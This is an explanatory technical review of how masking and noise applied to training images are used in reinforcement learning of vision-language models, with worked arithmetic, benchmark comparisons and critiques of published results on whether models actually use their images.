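# Perturbing images during training to make vision-language models robust and attentive to what they see

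## Why training images are perturbed

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Given a diagram of a right triangle with legs labelled 5 and 12, and the question "How long is the hypotenuse?", it should read the two labels and compute 13. But it can sometimes produce the right number from the wording of the question and what it learned from its training text, without reading the labels, and it is more likely to do this when the picture is blurred or grainy.

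One family of remedies is to perturb the training images, which means deliberately changing them in any way before the model receives them. The two most common perturbations are patch masking, which blacks out small squares of the image, usually at random, and diffusion noise, which mixes random grain into it. Developers train the model to keep its answer when the change is harmless and to change its answer when the perturbation removes the evidence. Most of the recent experiments do this during reinforcement learning, with models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

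### From pixels to tokens

Many of these experiments use Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba with a fairly typical design. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of 1,280 numbers. The connecting network combines the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the size the language model uses for words (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that these vectors then enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token (the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one).

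An 896 × 896 pixel image thus yields 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and 1,024 tokens, the figure *VTCBench* (2025) gives. The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the three parts and the four-to-one merging, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), but its patches are 16 pixels wide, so the same image yields 784 tokens.

### Why the wording can win

A short question might add twenty tokens to those thousand, yet the text alone is often enough to predict the answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, which predates today's models, explained that regularities in language and in the world are a simpler signal to learn from than pixels. A model can learn these regularities without learning to recognize what is in the picture. In the VQA dataset, then a standard collection of questions about photographs, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What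 sport is", and "2" was correct for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would have scored 87% on those questions, because the people writing them had the picture in front of them and seldom asked about things that were not in it.

Uneven training may also lead present-day models to favour text over images. Their language model has trained on trillions of text tokens, and their vision encoder on a smaller corpus. *When Language Overrules* (2025) lists this imbalance among the suspected causes, along with the higher information density of text. *MaLoRA* (2025) identifies a cause in the attention layers, where the image tokens' "keys" (the vectors that help decide how much weight each token receives) differ from those of the text. The behaviour is better established than any of these explanations. In *HumanVQA* (2026), even recent models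 answered 49 to 60% of the questions correctly without the image, though the questions came with answer options, so lucky guesses account for part of that.

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The models were more likely to give the answer in the picture when the picture was clearer and when their expectation, measured without the image, was weaker. Strong blur cut the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points in the seven cases where it was applied at a fixed model-input size, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between items, so much depends on the particular picture and question.

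### Two aims that ask for opposite responses

When an image is damaged, researchers want a model's output to change little if the evidence is intact (visual robustness) and a good deal if the evidence is missing (visual sensitivity). Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both terms in *Thinking with Deltas* and train for both properties at once.

Adding heavy grain to the image of the earlier triangle doesn't change the answer as long as the 5 and the 12 stay legible, so a robust model still answers 13. If a black square covers the longer leg and its label, the image no longer determines the length of the hypotenuse, and a sensitive model should lose confidence in 13. A model that answers from memory may stay confident, because the 5-12-13 triangle is common in schoolbooks and the visible 5 is a strong hint.

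Both pictures are damaged copies of the same original, but the model should keep its answer if the evidence is still visible and change it if the perturbation destroyed the evidence. If the noise is so heavy that nobody could read the labels, training the model to keep its answer teaches it to guess. If the black squares cover only empty background, training it to change its answer teaches it to abandon a correct reading for no reason.

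Which part of an image is altered matters more than how much of it is altered. Vankadaru and DuTell measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the answer in the picture minus its raw score for the expected answer. Greying out the unexpected object lowered the margin more than greying out the rest of the picture, and the difference was clear in ten of the eleven models. Greying out an area of the same size elsewhere barely changed the margin, by at most 0.13. These models were already trained, so the results show where in the picture the evidence is, but not whether training on such edits helps.

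Most training methods rely on the rule of thumb that noise preserves the evidence in an image and masking removes it, without locating that evidence. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose masking in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* because they found that even strong noise typically leaves the content recognisable. The rule held on average in tests by Gao and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.9% on six general reasoning benchmarks with the original images, 42.7% with diffusion noise and 27.5% with randomly masked patches.

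Averages hide differences between questions, though. *SIVA-RL* (Tang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) collected 906 examples that a model answered correctly from the original image, then masked random patches of each image. The model lost the right answer in 62.9% of cases and kept it in the other 37.1%. A kept answer is hard to interpret because the mask may have missed the evidence, the image may have contained the same fact twice, or the model may never have used the image. Even when the image was entirely black, the model lost the right answer in only 67.8% of cases. Masking therefore produces a sensitivity example for some questions but not others, and a method that treats all masked images alike will give some of them the wrong training signal.

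Robotics research has the same two aims. In *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), a robot's actions should stay the same when the table's texture changes and change when the target object moves. The researchers know which object matters when they build each altered view, but placing random squares over an arbitrary diagram involves no such knowledge. Goyal and colleagues obtained it in a more expensive way, by paying people to choose, from 24 similar photographs, one for which the same question had a different answer. Masking needs no human labour, but it can only remove the evidence for the original answer, without supplying a new correct one.

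### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning in which each training example has an image, a question and a short correct answer. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the correct one. *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for anything else. It also rewrites its multiple-choice questions as open ones, so that the model cannot get rewards by picking a letter.

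The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. It samples several complete answers, or rollouts, to the same question and scores each against the others. If the rewards of the G rollouts are R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

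$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, and a "clipping" rule limits how far a single update can push.

Suppose the model answers the triangle question four times, with 13, 13, 17 and 7. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now suppose that in the first rollout the model read both labels, and in the second it only remembered that 5 goes with 12 and 13. Both rollouts receive an advantage of +1 because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so training reinforces guessing as much as reading. If the model guesses 13 in all four rollouts, every reward equals the mean, every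 advantage is zero, and the question does not train the model to use the image.

Wang and colleagues examined 200 mistakes made by a 3-billion-parameter model after GRPO training and attributed 67% of them to perception, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a figure. They blame the training objective, which gives the model no incentive to ground its answers in the image. They may well be right, but the count alone cannot establish this, since a small model might misread diagrams under any objective.

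*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a common variant of GRPO. The method discards questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full. It also lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more, weights every token equally in long and short answers, and changes the penalty for overlong answers. On a text-only mathematics competition, these changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. None of the changes concerns images, and the reward still does not depend on where an answer came from.

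### Measuring a change in the output

Training directly for robustness or sensitivity requires measuring how much the output changed. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible outcome, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is multiplied by the first probability, and the results are summed.

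Say the model can only answer 13 or 17. With the original triangle it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With the grainy copy these become 0.88 and 0.12, and with the blacked-out leg 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence from original to grainy is about 0.002, and from original to blacked-out it is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

A robust model should show a small divergence in the first comparison, and a model that is sensitive to the image should show a large one in the second. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order, and would be 0.51 if measured from the blacked-out image's distribution to the original's. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens at every step, so the training code computes or estimates the divergence token by token along a rollout. GRPO often includes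 a separate KL term, unrelated to perturbed images, that keeps the model close to its starting point, but DAPO drops this term.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. For two outcomes, it is highest, at 0.69, when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. It falls to 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero when one answer is certain. Entropy that is too low or too high can cause problems during training. The DAPO researchers saw entropy fall so quickly in early runs that some groups of rollouts were nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. Wang and colleagues trained for a large divergence between the model's outputs on original and masked images, and found that rising entropy was a sign that training was about to collapse. A model can also appear robust by answering 50-50 whatever the image. The divergence between its outputs on the original and the noisy copy is then zero,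 but the model is useless. Gao and colleagues add a penalty on entropy to prevent this.

### Older roots in image classification

Perturbing training images is a much older practice than building vision-language models. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that adding a little noise to a neural network's inputs during training acts much like a penalty on functions that change too abruptly. Random erasing, from 2017, overwrites a random rectangle in each training picture so that a classifier cannot rely on any one part of an object. Masked autoencoders, from 2021, hide about three quarters of an image's patches and learn to reconstruct the missing pixels, which prepares them well for recognising objects. A classifier's label nearly always stays correct after these changes, because a cat with one ear covered is still a cat. When the input also includes a question, the original answer may no longer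 be correct, because the question may be about the part that was covered.

### The tests that recur

Geometry3K consists of geometry problems with diagrams. Liu and colleagues train on its 2,100 training problems, so its test set is in-domain for them, meaning that it comes from the same source as their training data. Gao and colleagues train on a different collection, ViRL39K, and count Geometry3K as out-of-domain. MathVerse presents each problem in several versions that shift information from the text into the diagram, to test whether the model reads diagrams at all. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning over many kinds of pictures, including charts, plots and photographs. MathVision contains illustrated problems from mathematics competitions. WeMath breaks problems down by the concepts they need, to separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine it.

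The other two are closer to tests of perception. HallusionBench contains questions about illusions, charts and doctored images that mislead a model answering from memory. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in a photograph, and the right answer is no for half of them.

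## Testing whether a model uses its image

A benchmark score does not show whether a model got its answers from the image. The simplest check is to repeat the questions before and after training with the image degraded, blanked out or missing. Without the results from before training, nobody can tell whether training caused a weakness or the model already had it.

### Five versions of each question

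The original image gives the reference score. Each of the other four versions gives a gap to compare with it.

| What the model receives | What a drop from the original score shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noised image, evidence still legible | How much harm noise does (robustness) | A model that ignores the image shows no drop either |
| Image with random patches masked | How much the answers depend on what the patches hid (sensitivity) | The mask may miss the evidence, or the question may not need it |
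| Blank image | How many right answers depend on the picture at all | Lucky guesses, and questions that the text alone answers |
| No image | The same, with the image tokens gone too | Refusals, and an input format that may have been rare in training |

If adding noise to the images doesn't lower a model's score but replacing them with blank images lowers it by 30 points, the model uses the images and tolerates noise. If neither change lowers the score, the model is answering from the text, so its stable score under noise isn't evidence of robustness.

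The wording, answer options, sampling settings and answer-checking program should stay the same throughout. It also helps to keep the result for every question. *HumanVQA* used its blind run to pick out the questions each model missed without the image (317 to 498 of the 960), then repeated its analysis on those questions alone.

A no-image score is an imperfect measure of what the language model knows. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model it was built on, on exam questions without pictures. LLaVA did consistently worse and was more overconfident. Blank images avoid the unfamiliar text-only format but give the model a misleading picture, so it is worth running both tests.

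Results should report refusals and empty responses separately from wrong answers. Declining to answer is the right response to a missing image, but most scoring programs count it as a mistake. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions to five models with and without the image, but only 19,607 of the 23,755 pairs of responses were usable, including just 805 of GPT-5.5's 4,751. Models can also fail to decline, as in *MIRAGE* (2026), where they described images they had not been given and reasoned from those descriptions.

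### Allowing for guesses

The *MIRAGE* researchers divide accuracy without images by accuracy with them. For every pairing of a frontier model and a benchmark that they tried, the result was above one half. This ratio gives credit for lucky guesses, though. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level first:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

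Here *a* is accuracy and *c* is the score from random guessing, which is zero for open-ended questions. A value of 1 means the model does as well without the image as with it, and 0 means it does no better than chance without the image.

Correcting for guessing can matter a great deal. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 49.3% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 40.9% without the images. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, it scored 46.5% with the diagrams and 39.4% without them. The uncorrected ratios are nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. But guessing alone would earn 37.7% on BLINK and 26.0% on MathVerse, so the corrected ratios are 0.27 and 0.66. Without images, the model loses most of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK but keeps most of it on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions.

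Question format matters for the same reason. Without images, the same model's score fell from 50.4% to 11.5% on MathVista's open-ended questions, but only from 72.5% to 51.2% on its multiple-choice questions.

### Noise and masking before training

In the tests by Gao and colleagues mentioned earlier, noise lowered untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on six general benchmarks by 0.2 points, and masking lowered it by 15.4. On four medical benchmarks, noise lowered the score by 0.3 points and masking by 20.9. On the general benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points with noise and lost 10.2 with masking.

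Results on individual benchmarks vary much more than the averages. Masking cut the 7-billion-parameter model's Geometry3K score from 33.8% to 8.0%, but lowered its score on MMK12, a set of school mathematics and science problems, by only 4.1 points. Many MMK12 questions can probably be answered without their images. Noise lowered the Geometry3K score by 3.3 points, a larger drop than on any other benchmark, perhaps because it can hide the small labels in Geometry3K's diagrams.

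These results are good evidence that the untrained model uses its images on at least some benchmarks. They are weaker evidence of robustness, because image noise also does little harm on questions a model answers from the text. Running the untrained model on blank images would have distinguished robustness from answering from the text, but Gao and colleagues report blank-image scores only for trained models.

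### Does training produce "blind reasoners"?

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and, separately, with DAPO. They tested both models on the six general benchmarks with blank images (randomly black or white) and with no images.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original images | Blank images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Trained with GRPO | 62.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
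| Trained with DAPO | 55.8% | 55.4% | 56.3% |

Without images, the GRPO model scored only 3.7 points lower, and the DAPO model scored half a point higher. Gao and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct answers turns models into "blind reasoners" that exploit the wording and treat the image as a distraction. The scores are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it.

The main missing figure is the untrained model's score without images. If it was 39%, images added 4 points before training and 3.7 after GRPO, so training hardly changed how much the model relied on them. If it was 25%, images added 18 points before training, and Gao and colleagues are right. The masked score of 27.5% makes 25% more plausible, but a partly hidden diagram can mislead a model in ways a blank one cannot. The table shows that the GRPO model did better without images than the untrained model did with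 them. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something other than reading images, such as better reasoning about the text or more reliable formatting of answers.

The choice of benchmarks also favours blind answers. Wang and colleagues rated by hand how much the questions in common benchmarks depend on the image. In three benchmarks, every question depended heavily on it: LogicVista (logic puzzles), a counting test with synthetic scenes, and MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). Gao and colleagues used none of these three in their blind test.

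Their published examples show how a model can answer correctly without seeing the image. One question asks which statement about making ammonia is false, and anyone who knows the chemistry can answer it without the image. In another, the model calculated an area of 12.5, found no such option and picked 25, which was correct. In a third, it calculated an angle of 75° but chose 105°, which was also correct.

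In one example that is harder to explain, the question is how many items in a bar chart sold fewer than five units in at least one store. Without the image, the DAPO model listed bars called "Mill", "Cop" and "Dot" and gave sales figures for each. It gave the same names and figures when it had the chart. Gao and colleagues call the numbers hallucinated, but the model is unlikely to have invented matching ones by chance. It may have memorised the chart during earlier training, or the image may have reached it by mistake. Gemini-3-Pro, which they used to shorten the transcripts for publication, may also have introduced the details.

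The DAPO result may not hold for DAPO in general, because the blind test may have used a model whose training had collapsed. Wang and colleagues report that their DAPO-7B run collapsed late in training, and that its average on general benchmarks rose from 57.6% to 64.8% when they added a penalty on entropy. Five of the six scores that Gao and colleagues report with original images match, after rounding, the ones Wang and colleagues had published for DAPO-7B six months earlier. Only MMK12 differs, at 71.9% against 75.9%. Gao and colleagues write that they retrained the baselines, but separate training runs rarely agree so closely. The half-point gain is also too small to mean much without an error estimate.

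One entry in the published table appears to be wrong. The table gives the GRPO model's MathVista score without images as 34.1%, but marks it as a fall of 3.5 points from 65.5%, which would make it 62.0%. The stated average of 58.3% also requires 62.0%. With 34.1%, the average would be 53.7%, and the average loss without images would be 8.3 points instead of 3.7. The 34.1% is probably a copying error, since it is also the Geometry3K score in the next column. However, a score that low is plausible without images. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model fell from about 62% to 33% on MathVista without images, pooling the two question formats.

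### Using an image and learning from one

Ye and colleagues ran the comparison needed to test the "blind reasoner" claim. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with GRPO and tested it before and after training, with the real diagrams and with plain grey images. Before training, it scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 9.0% with the grey images. After training, it scored 41.3% with the diagrams and 10.9% with the grey images. The diagrams added 8.5 points before training and 30.4 after, so this model came to depend on them more.

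On the same benchmark, Gao and colleagues report that their GRPO model scores 34.1% without images. Their model is larger and was trained on a different collection, but it is unclear whether these differences explain such a wide gap. Either way, GRPO does not always produce a model that can answer well without images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) supports this with questions written to resist guessing. Without the image, open models drop to their text-only floor on these questions. GRPO training raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on all four variants of them.

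Ye and colleagues also trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning on grey images only, then tested them with the real diagrams. These copies achieved 52% of the gain from normal training. At 7 billion parameters the share was 78%, based on a single pair of runs. Better formatting does not explain the result, because the share was about the same on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. A model can therefore need the image at test time without having learned anything from images in training. Testing with blank images measures how much a model uses its images, but showing that it learned from them requires a second training run on blank images.

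The training questions are probably part of the reason. On open-ended questions from ViRL39K, the collection that both Gao and Wang train on, Google's Gemma-3 scored 43.0% with images and 31.2% without. A model can therefore earn many of the rewards without the image, and running the blind test on the training set before training shows how many.

Ye and colleagues then built questions whose text gives almost no clue to the answer. Each shows labelled points on a grid and asks, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, without naming that point. On new and more crowded scenes, 30 steps of training on real images raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0%, while training on grey images gave essentially no gain.

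### Reading the wrong answers

Blind tests concern the answers a model gets right, whereas Wang and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers by hand, drawn from Geometry3K, MMK12, LogicVista and MathVerse. They classed 67% as perceptual errors. The rest were faulty reasoning, arithmetic mistakes, and final answers that contradicted the reasoning before them. With 200 cases, sampling error alone is about 6.5 percentage points either way.

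This count doesn't fit well with the idea that the model reasons without looking at the image. A model that attaches a label to the wrong side of a triangle has at least read the label. But making up a length without looking also counts as misreading. Rerunning the questions the model got wrong with a blank image would help tell these cases apart, since a mistake that stays the same probably didn't come from the picture. Counting the untrained model's errors in the same way would show whether GRPO made perception better or worse.

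Fixing perception does not always fix the answer, either. Wang and colleagues followed 60 of the perception errors into a model trained with their own masking method. The new model answered 41% correctly, misread the image again in 24% and made a different kind of mistake in 25%. (The published shares add up to 90%.)

### Changing only the evidence

Blanking an image removes everything in it, so changing only the evidence needed for the answer is a more precise test. If the 5 in the earlier triangle becomes a 9, the hypotenuse becomes 15 instead of 13, and a model that still answers 13 has not used the new label.

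*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but one small edit gives them different correct answers. The edit changes a count, a visible property such as a printed value, a position, or a rule such as the axis of a mirror. For 515 pairs, a program draws the scene from a list of its contents, changes one item, draws it again and calculates both answers. The other 172 start from MathVision problems. The researchers first dropped problems where replacing the whole image with noise barely changed a model's answer probabilities (a KL divergence of 0.1 or less). A model then listed the relevant objects and planned an edit, an image generator made the edit, and people checked the result.

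They report two measures. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs where the model answers both images correctly. The collapse rate covers only the pairs where it gets at least one image right, and is the share of these where it gives the same answer to both. These are some of the results for 24 models, from May 2026:

| Model | Single-image accuracy | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
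| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 9.2% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |

Much of the research on perturbed training images relies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which repeated its answer in more than half of the pairs where it got at least one answer right. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5-mini had similar pair accuracy, but GPT-5-mini repeated its answer nearly ten times as often as Kimi K2.6, a difference that ordinary accuracy would not show.

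Zhu and colleagues ran plain GRPO as the baseline for their own training method. Plain GRPO reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's collapse rate in all four categories, and the average fell from 48.8% to 44.1%. This is a single run on different training data, but the result also goes against the "blind reasoner" reading.

Edits like these reveal more than a blank image does about whether a model uses the picture. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the picture cannot get both images right, so relying on the question's wording does not raise its pair accuracy. Guessing at random among four options would get both right for only one pair in sixteen. The edited image also looks like an ordinary problem and has a correct answer, so it gives no grounds for a refusal. Edits also test whether the model reads the particular fact that determines the answer. For example, a model might read from a chart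 which items are on sale but guess their prices. It would do badly with a blank image and so appear to use the picture, but changing a price would show that it was guessing.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues also made edits of the same size in parts of the image that don't affect the answer. Across five models, edits to the evidence changed 76 to 96% of answers, while irrelevant edits changed 2 to 40%. The 40% was for GPT-5-mini, so some of its changed answers reflect instability more than attention to the evidence.

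A repeated answer can still mean either that the model ignored the visual evidence or that it looked and missed the change. Collapse was most common when the edit was smallest, which suggests that missed changes account for part of it. The two images should also go into separate conversations. When Zhu and colleagues showed them one after the other in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus kept its earlier answer in 39.2% of cases. Its collapse rate was 6.8% when it saw them separately, although the two figures use slightly different definitions.

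## Choosing a perturbation

Masking removes parts of an image and leaves the rest unchanged, while noise slightly alters every pixel. Cropping discards everything outside a rectangle, and rotation keeps most of the picture but changes its orientation. Whether the perturbed image still supports the original answer depends on the operation and on the location and size of the evidence.

### Random patch masking

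Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The code divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each square. If the number is below the masking ratio *p*, the square turns black. The draws are independent, so *p* is the expected share of black squares, and the actual share varies. With *p* = 0.6, an 896 × 896 image has 4,096 squares, of which about 2,458 turn black, with a standard deviation of about 31. A 140 × 140 image has only 100 squares, so its share of black squares varies more, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

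Suppose the label "12" in the earlier triangle covers four squares. All four turn black with a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%, and all four stay visible with a probability of 0.4⁴, or 3%. In the other 84% of cases, the label is partly hidden and may still be legible. A side of the triangle that crosses thirty squares keeps about twelve visible pieces, enough to show where it runs. Random masking therefore destroys small details and leaves large shapes recognisable. A detail is also more likely to survive if the image repeats it. If it fits in one square, it disappears 60% of the time when shown once, but only 36% of the time when shown in two places.

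The squares are 14 pixels wide, the same as Qwen2.5-VL's patches. If the two grids line up and nothing resizes the image afterwards, each black square covers exactly one patch. The model then merges every four patches into one token, so at *p* = 0.6 only 13% of the image tokens lose all their content. Qwen3-VL's patches are 16 pixels wide, so the squares cross patch boundaries and leave many patches partly black.

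### Masking the salient patches

Random squares often miss the evidence, so Wang and colleagues tried masking the important parts of the image, which they located with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on unlabeled images. For each image, they took the attention maps from layers 6 to 9, which record how much each patch draws on every other patch. They averaged each layer's maps over its attention heads, summed the attention each patch received, and averaged these sums over the four layers. They then blacked out the chosen share of patches with the highest scores. The same image always gets the same mask, whereas random masking can draw a new one each time.

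Random masking worked better. When Wang and colleagues trained models to give different outputs for original and masked images, with 60% of patches masked, the results were:

| Overall accuracy | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 47.92% | 58.78% |
| Salient masking | 48.42% | 60.47% |
| Random masking | 49.26% | 60.86% |

Random masking beats salient masking by 0.84 points for the smaller model and 0.39 for the larger. Without repeated training runs, the second gap could easily be chance. But random masking also needs less compute, since it doesn't use a second network, so there is little reason to prefer salient masking.

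It is less clear why aiming the masks at salient regions didn't help. Wang and colleagues first suggest that hiding whole salient regions makes the model attend to all objects indiscriminately, but later suggest nearly the opposite, that it makes the model concentrate on one central region. They measured how evenly the trained models spread their attention over the image, with 1 being perfectly even. For the 7-billion-parameter models on Geometry3K, the averages were 0.946 after random masking and 0.940 after salient masking. For the 3-billion-parameter models, both averages were 0.952. These differences are too small to support either explanation.

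They also examined questions that the randomly masked model got right and the salient version got wrong, and found that most of the errors were in perception. But perception errors were also the most common kind under plain GRPO, and the sample left out the questions on which the salient version did better.

A simpler explanation is that DINOv2 never receives the question. It ranks the parts of a picture by how much they stand out, whether the question is about the most prominent object or a tiny label in the corner. In a sparse diagram, the lines and labels may also cover less than 60% of the patches, so blacking out the top 60% could erase the whole figure, much like blanking the image. The scores fit this explanation, since a completely black image gave the 3-billion-parameter model 48.51%, almost the same as salient masking.

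### Blanking the whole image

Full blanking replaces every pixel with one colour. This is certain to remove the evidence, but it is a crude training signal because a model can learn to respond differently to a blank image than to a real picture without using what the picture shows. Wang and colleagues advise against full blanking for a similar reason, and in their experiments it also made training collapse sooner than partial masking did.

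With partial masking, the original and masked images both look like pictures of something, and they differ in their details. The model has to use some of those details for its output to change, although it could also learn to react to the black squares themselves.

### Plain Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every colour value of every pixel. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the code then clips any result outside the permitted range. The strength of the noise depends on both σ and the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 is mild and equivalent to 25.5 on the common scale of 0 to 255. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a σ of 0.1 would be invisible.

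Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring What Matters*, used noise with a σ of 189 on the 0-to-255 scale, which pushes about half of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. Large shapes remain visible through this very heavy grain because white paper still averages about 187 after clipping and black ink about 68, and the noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels out over an area. Small digits and thin lines disappear first because they have few pixels to average over.

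Noise and masking therefore both tend to obscure small details more than large shapes. Noise degrades all small labels to a similar degree, while masking hides some completely and leaves others sharp.

### Diffusion noise

Diffusion noise also uses Gaussian random numbers, but it fades the picture as it adds them. Gao and colleagues give the formula as

$$I_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{1-\beta}\;I + \sqrt{\beta}\;\varepsilon$$

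where *I* is the image, ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (pure noise). The square roots keep the overall spread of pixel values constant. If the image has a variance of 1, the result has a variance of (1 − β) + β, which is again 1. *Noise schedules considered harmful* (2024) calls this "variance-preserving" and points out that pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1 really have a variance below 1. For such images, the noise is somewhat stronger relative to the picture than β suggests.

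At β = 0.1, the image has a weight of √0.9 = 0.95 and the noise a weight of √0.1 = 0.32. At β = 0.5, both weights are 0.71. To see what this does to a diagram, let white be +1 and black −1:

- **β = 0.1:** White pixels average 0.95 and black ones −0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Only about one pixel in 740 ends up on the wrong side of mid-grey.
- **β = 0.5:** White pixels average 0.71 and black ones −0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.71. About 16% of pixels end up on the wrong side. Averaging over blocks of three by three pixels brings the error rate back to one in 740, so a thick line survives and a hairline may not.

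The pixel scale matters here too. If black is 0 and white is 1, the contrast is half as large under the same formula, and β = 0.5 puts 31% of pixels on the wrong side.

Dividing the formula by √(1 − β) shows how diffusion noise relates to the plain kind. The result is the original image plus Gaussian noise with

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}}$$

This is 0.33 at β = 0.1 and exactly 1 at β = 0.5. Apart from clipping, applying diffusion noise is therefore the same as adding Gaussian noise and then reducing the contrast.

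That gives reason to doubt the one direct comparison between them. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions, and it averaged 73.0% with diffusion noise at step 100, 71.2% with plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, and 70.4% with GRPO alone. They credit diffusion noise for being "structured", which they say preserves meaning better than "unstructured" Gaussian noise. But their formula draws ε independently for every pixel, so their diffusion noise has no more structure than plain Gaussian noise.

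The two settings probably differed in strength instead. If step 100 means β = 0.1, the diffusion noise was equivalent to σ = 0.33, more than three times the σ of the plain noise on the same pixel scale. Half of the lead came from one of the four test sets, the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, where the scores were 80.2% and 76.5%. A fair test would set the plain noise's σ to 0.33 and repeat the training several times.

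### What a noise step means

Researchers usually report the strength of diffusion noise as a step number, such as 500, but a step number doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of noise. Gao and colleagues calculate β by dividing the step by a maximum, which they don't state. Step 500 gives β = 0.5 if the maximum is 1,000 and β = 0.25 if it is 2,000.

Image-generating diffusion models usually follow a different rule, as in Cerebras' *Source code for modelzoo.vision.pytorch.dit.layers.GaussianDiffusion*. There, a table lists a small β for every step, and the code multiplies the remaining shares together. After *t* steps, the image's weight is the square root of

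$$\bar{\alpha}_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$$

and the noise's weight is the square root of 1 − ᾱₜ. In this rule, each β is the noise added in a single step, whereas in Gao and colleagues' formula β is the total.

The result depends on the table of β values. The documentation page *noise schedules* has an example in which β rises along an S-shaped curve from 0.0001 to 0.02. The calculations below assume the table has 1,000 steps, and those in the last row use β values divided by four.

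| Rule | Image weight at step 500 | Noise weight at step 500 | Equivalent total β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step divided by 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Step divided by 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| S-shaped table up to 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| The same table, divided by four | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The noise is 1.5 times as strong as the image in the third row, but only about 0.6 times as strong in the fourth. Which row has more noise can also change with the step. At step 100, dividing by 1,000 gives a noise weight of 0.32, while the S-shaped table gives 0.14 because its first entries are very small. Two training runs that lower the step number in the same way can therefore reduce the noise at quite different rates.

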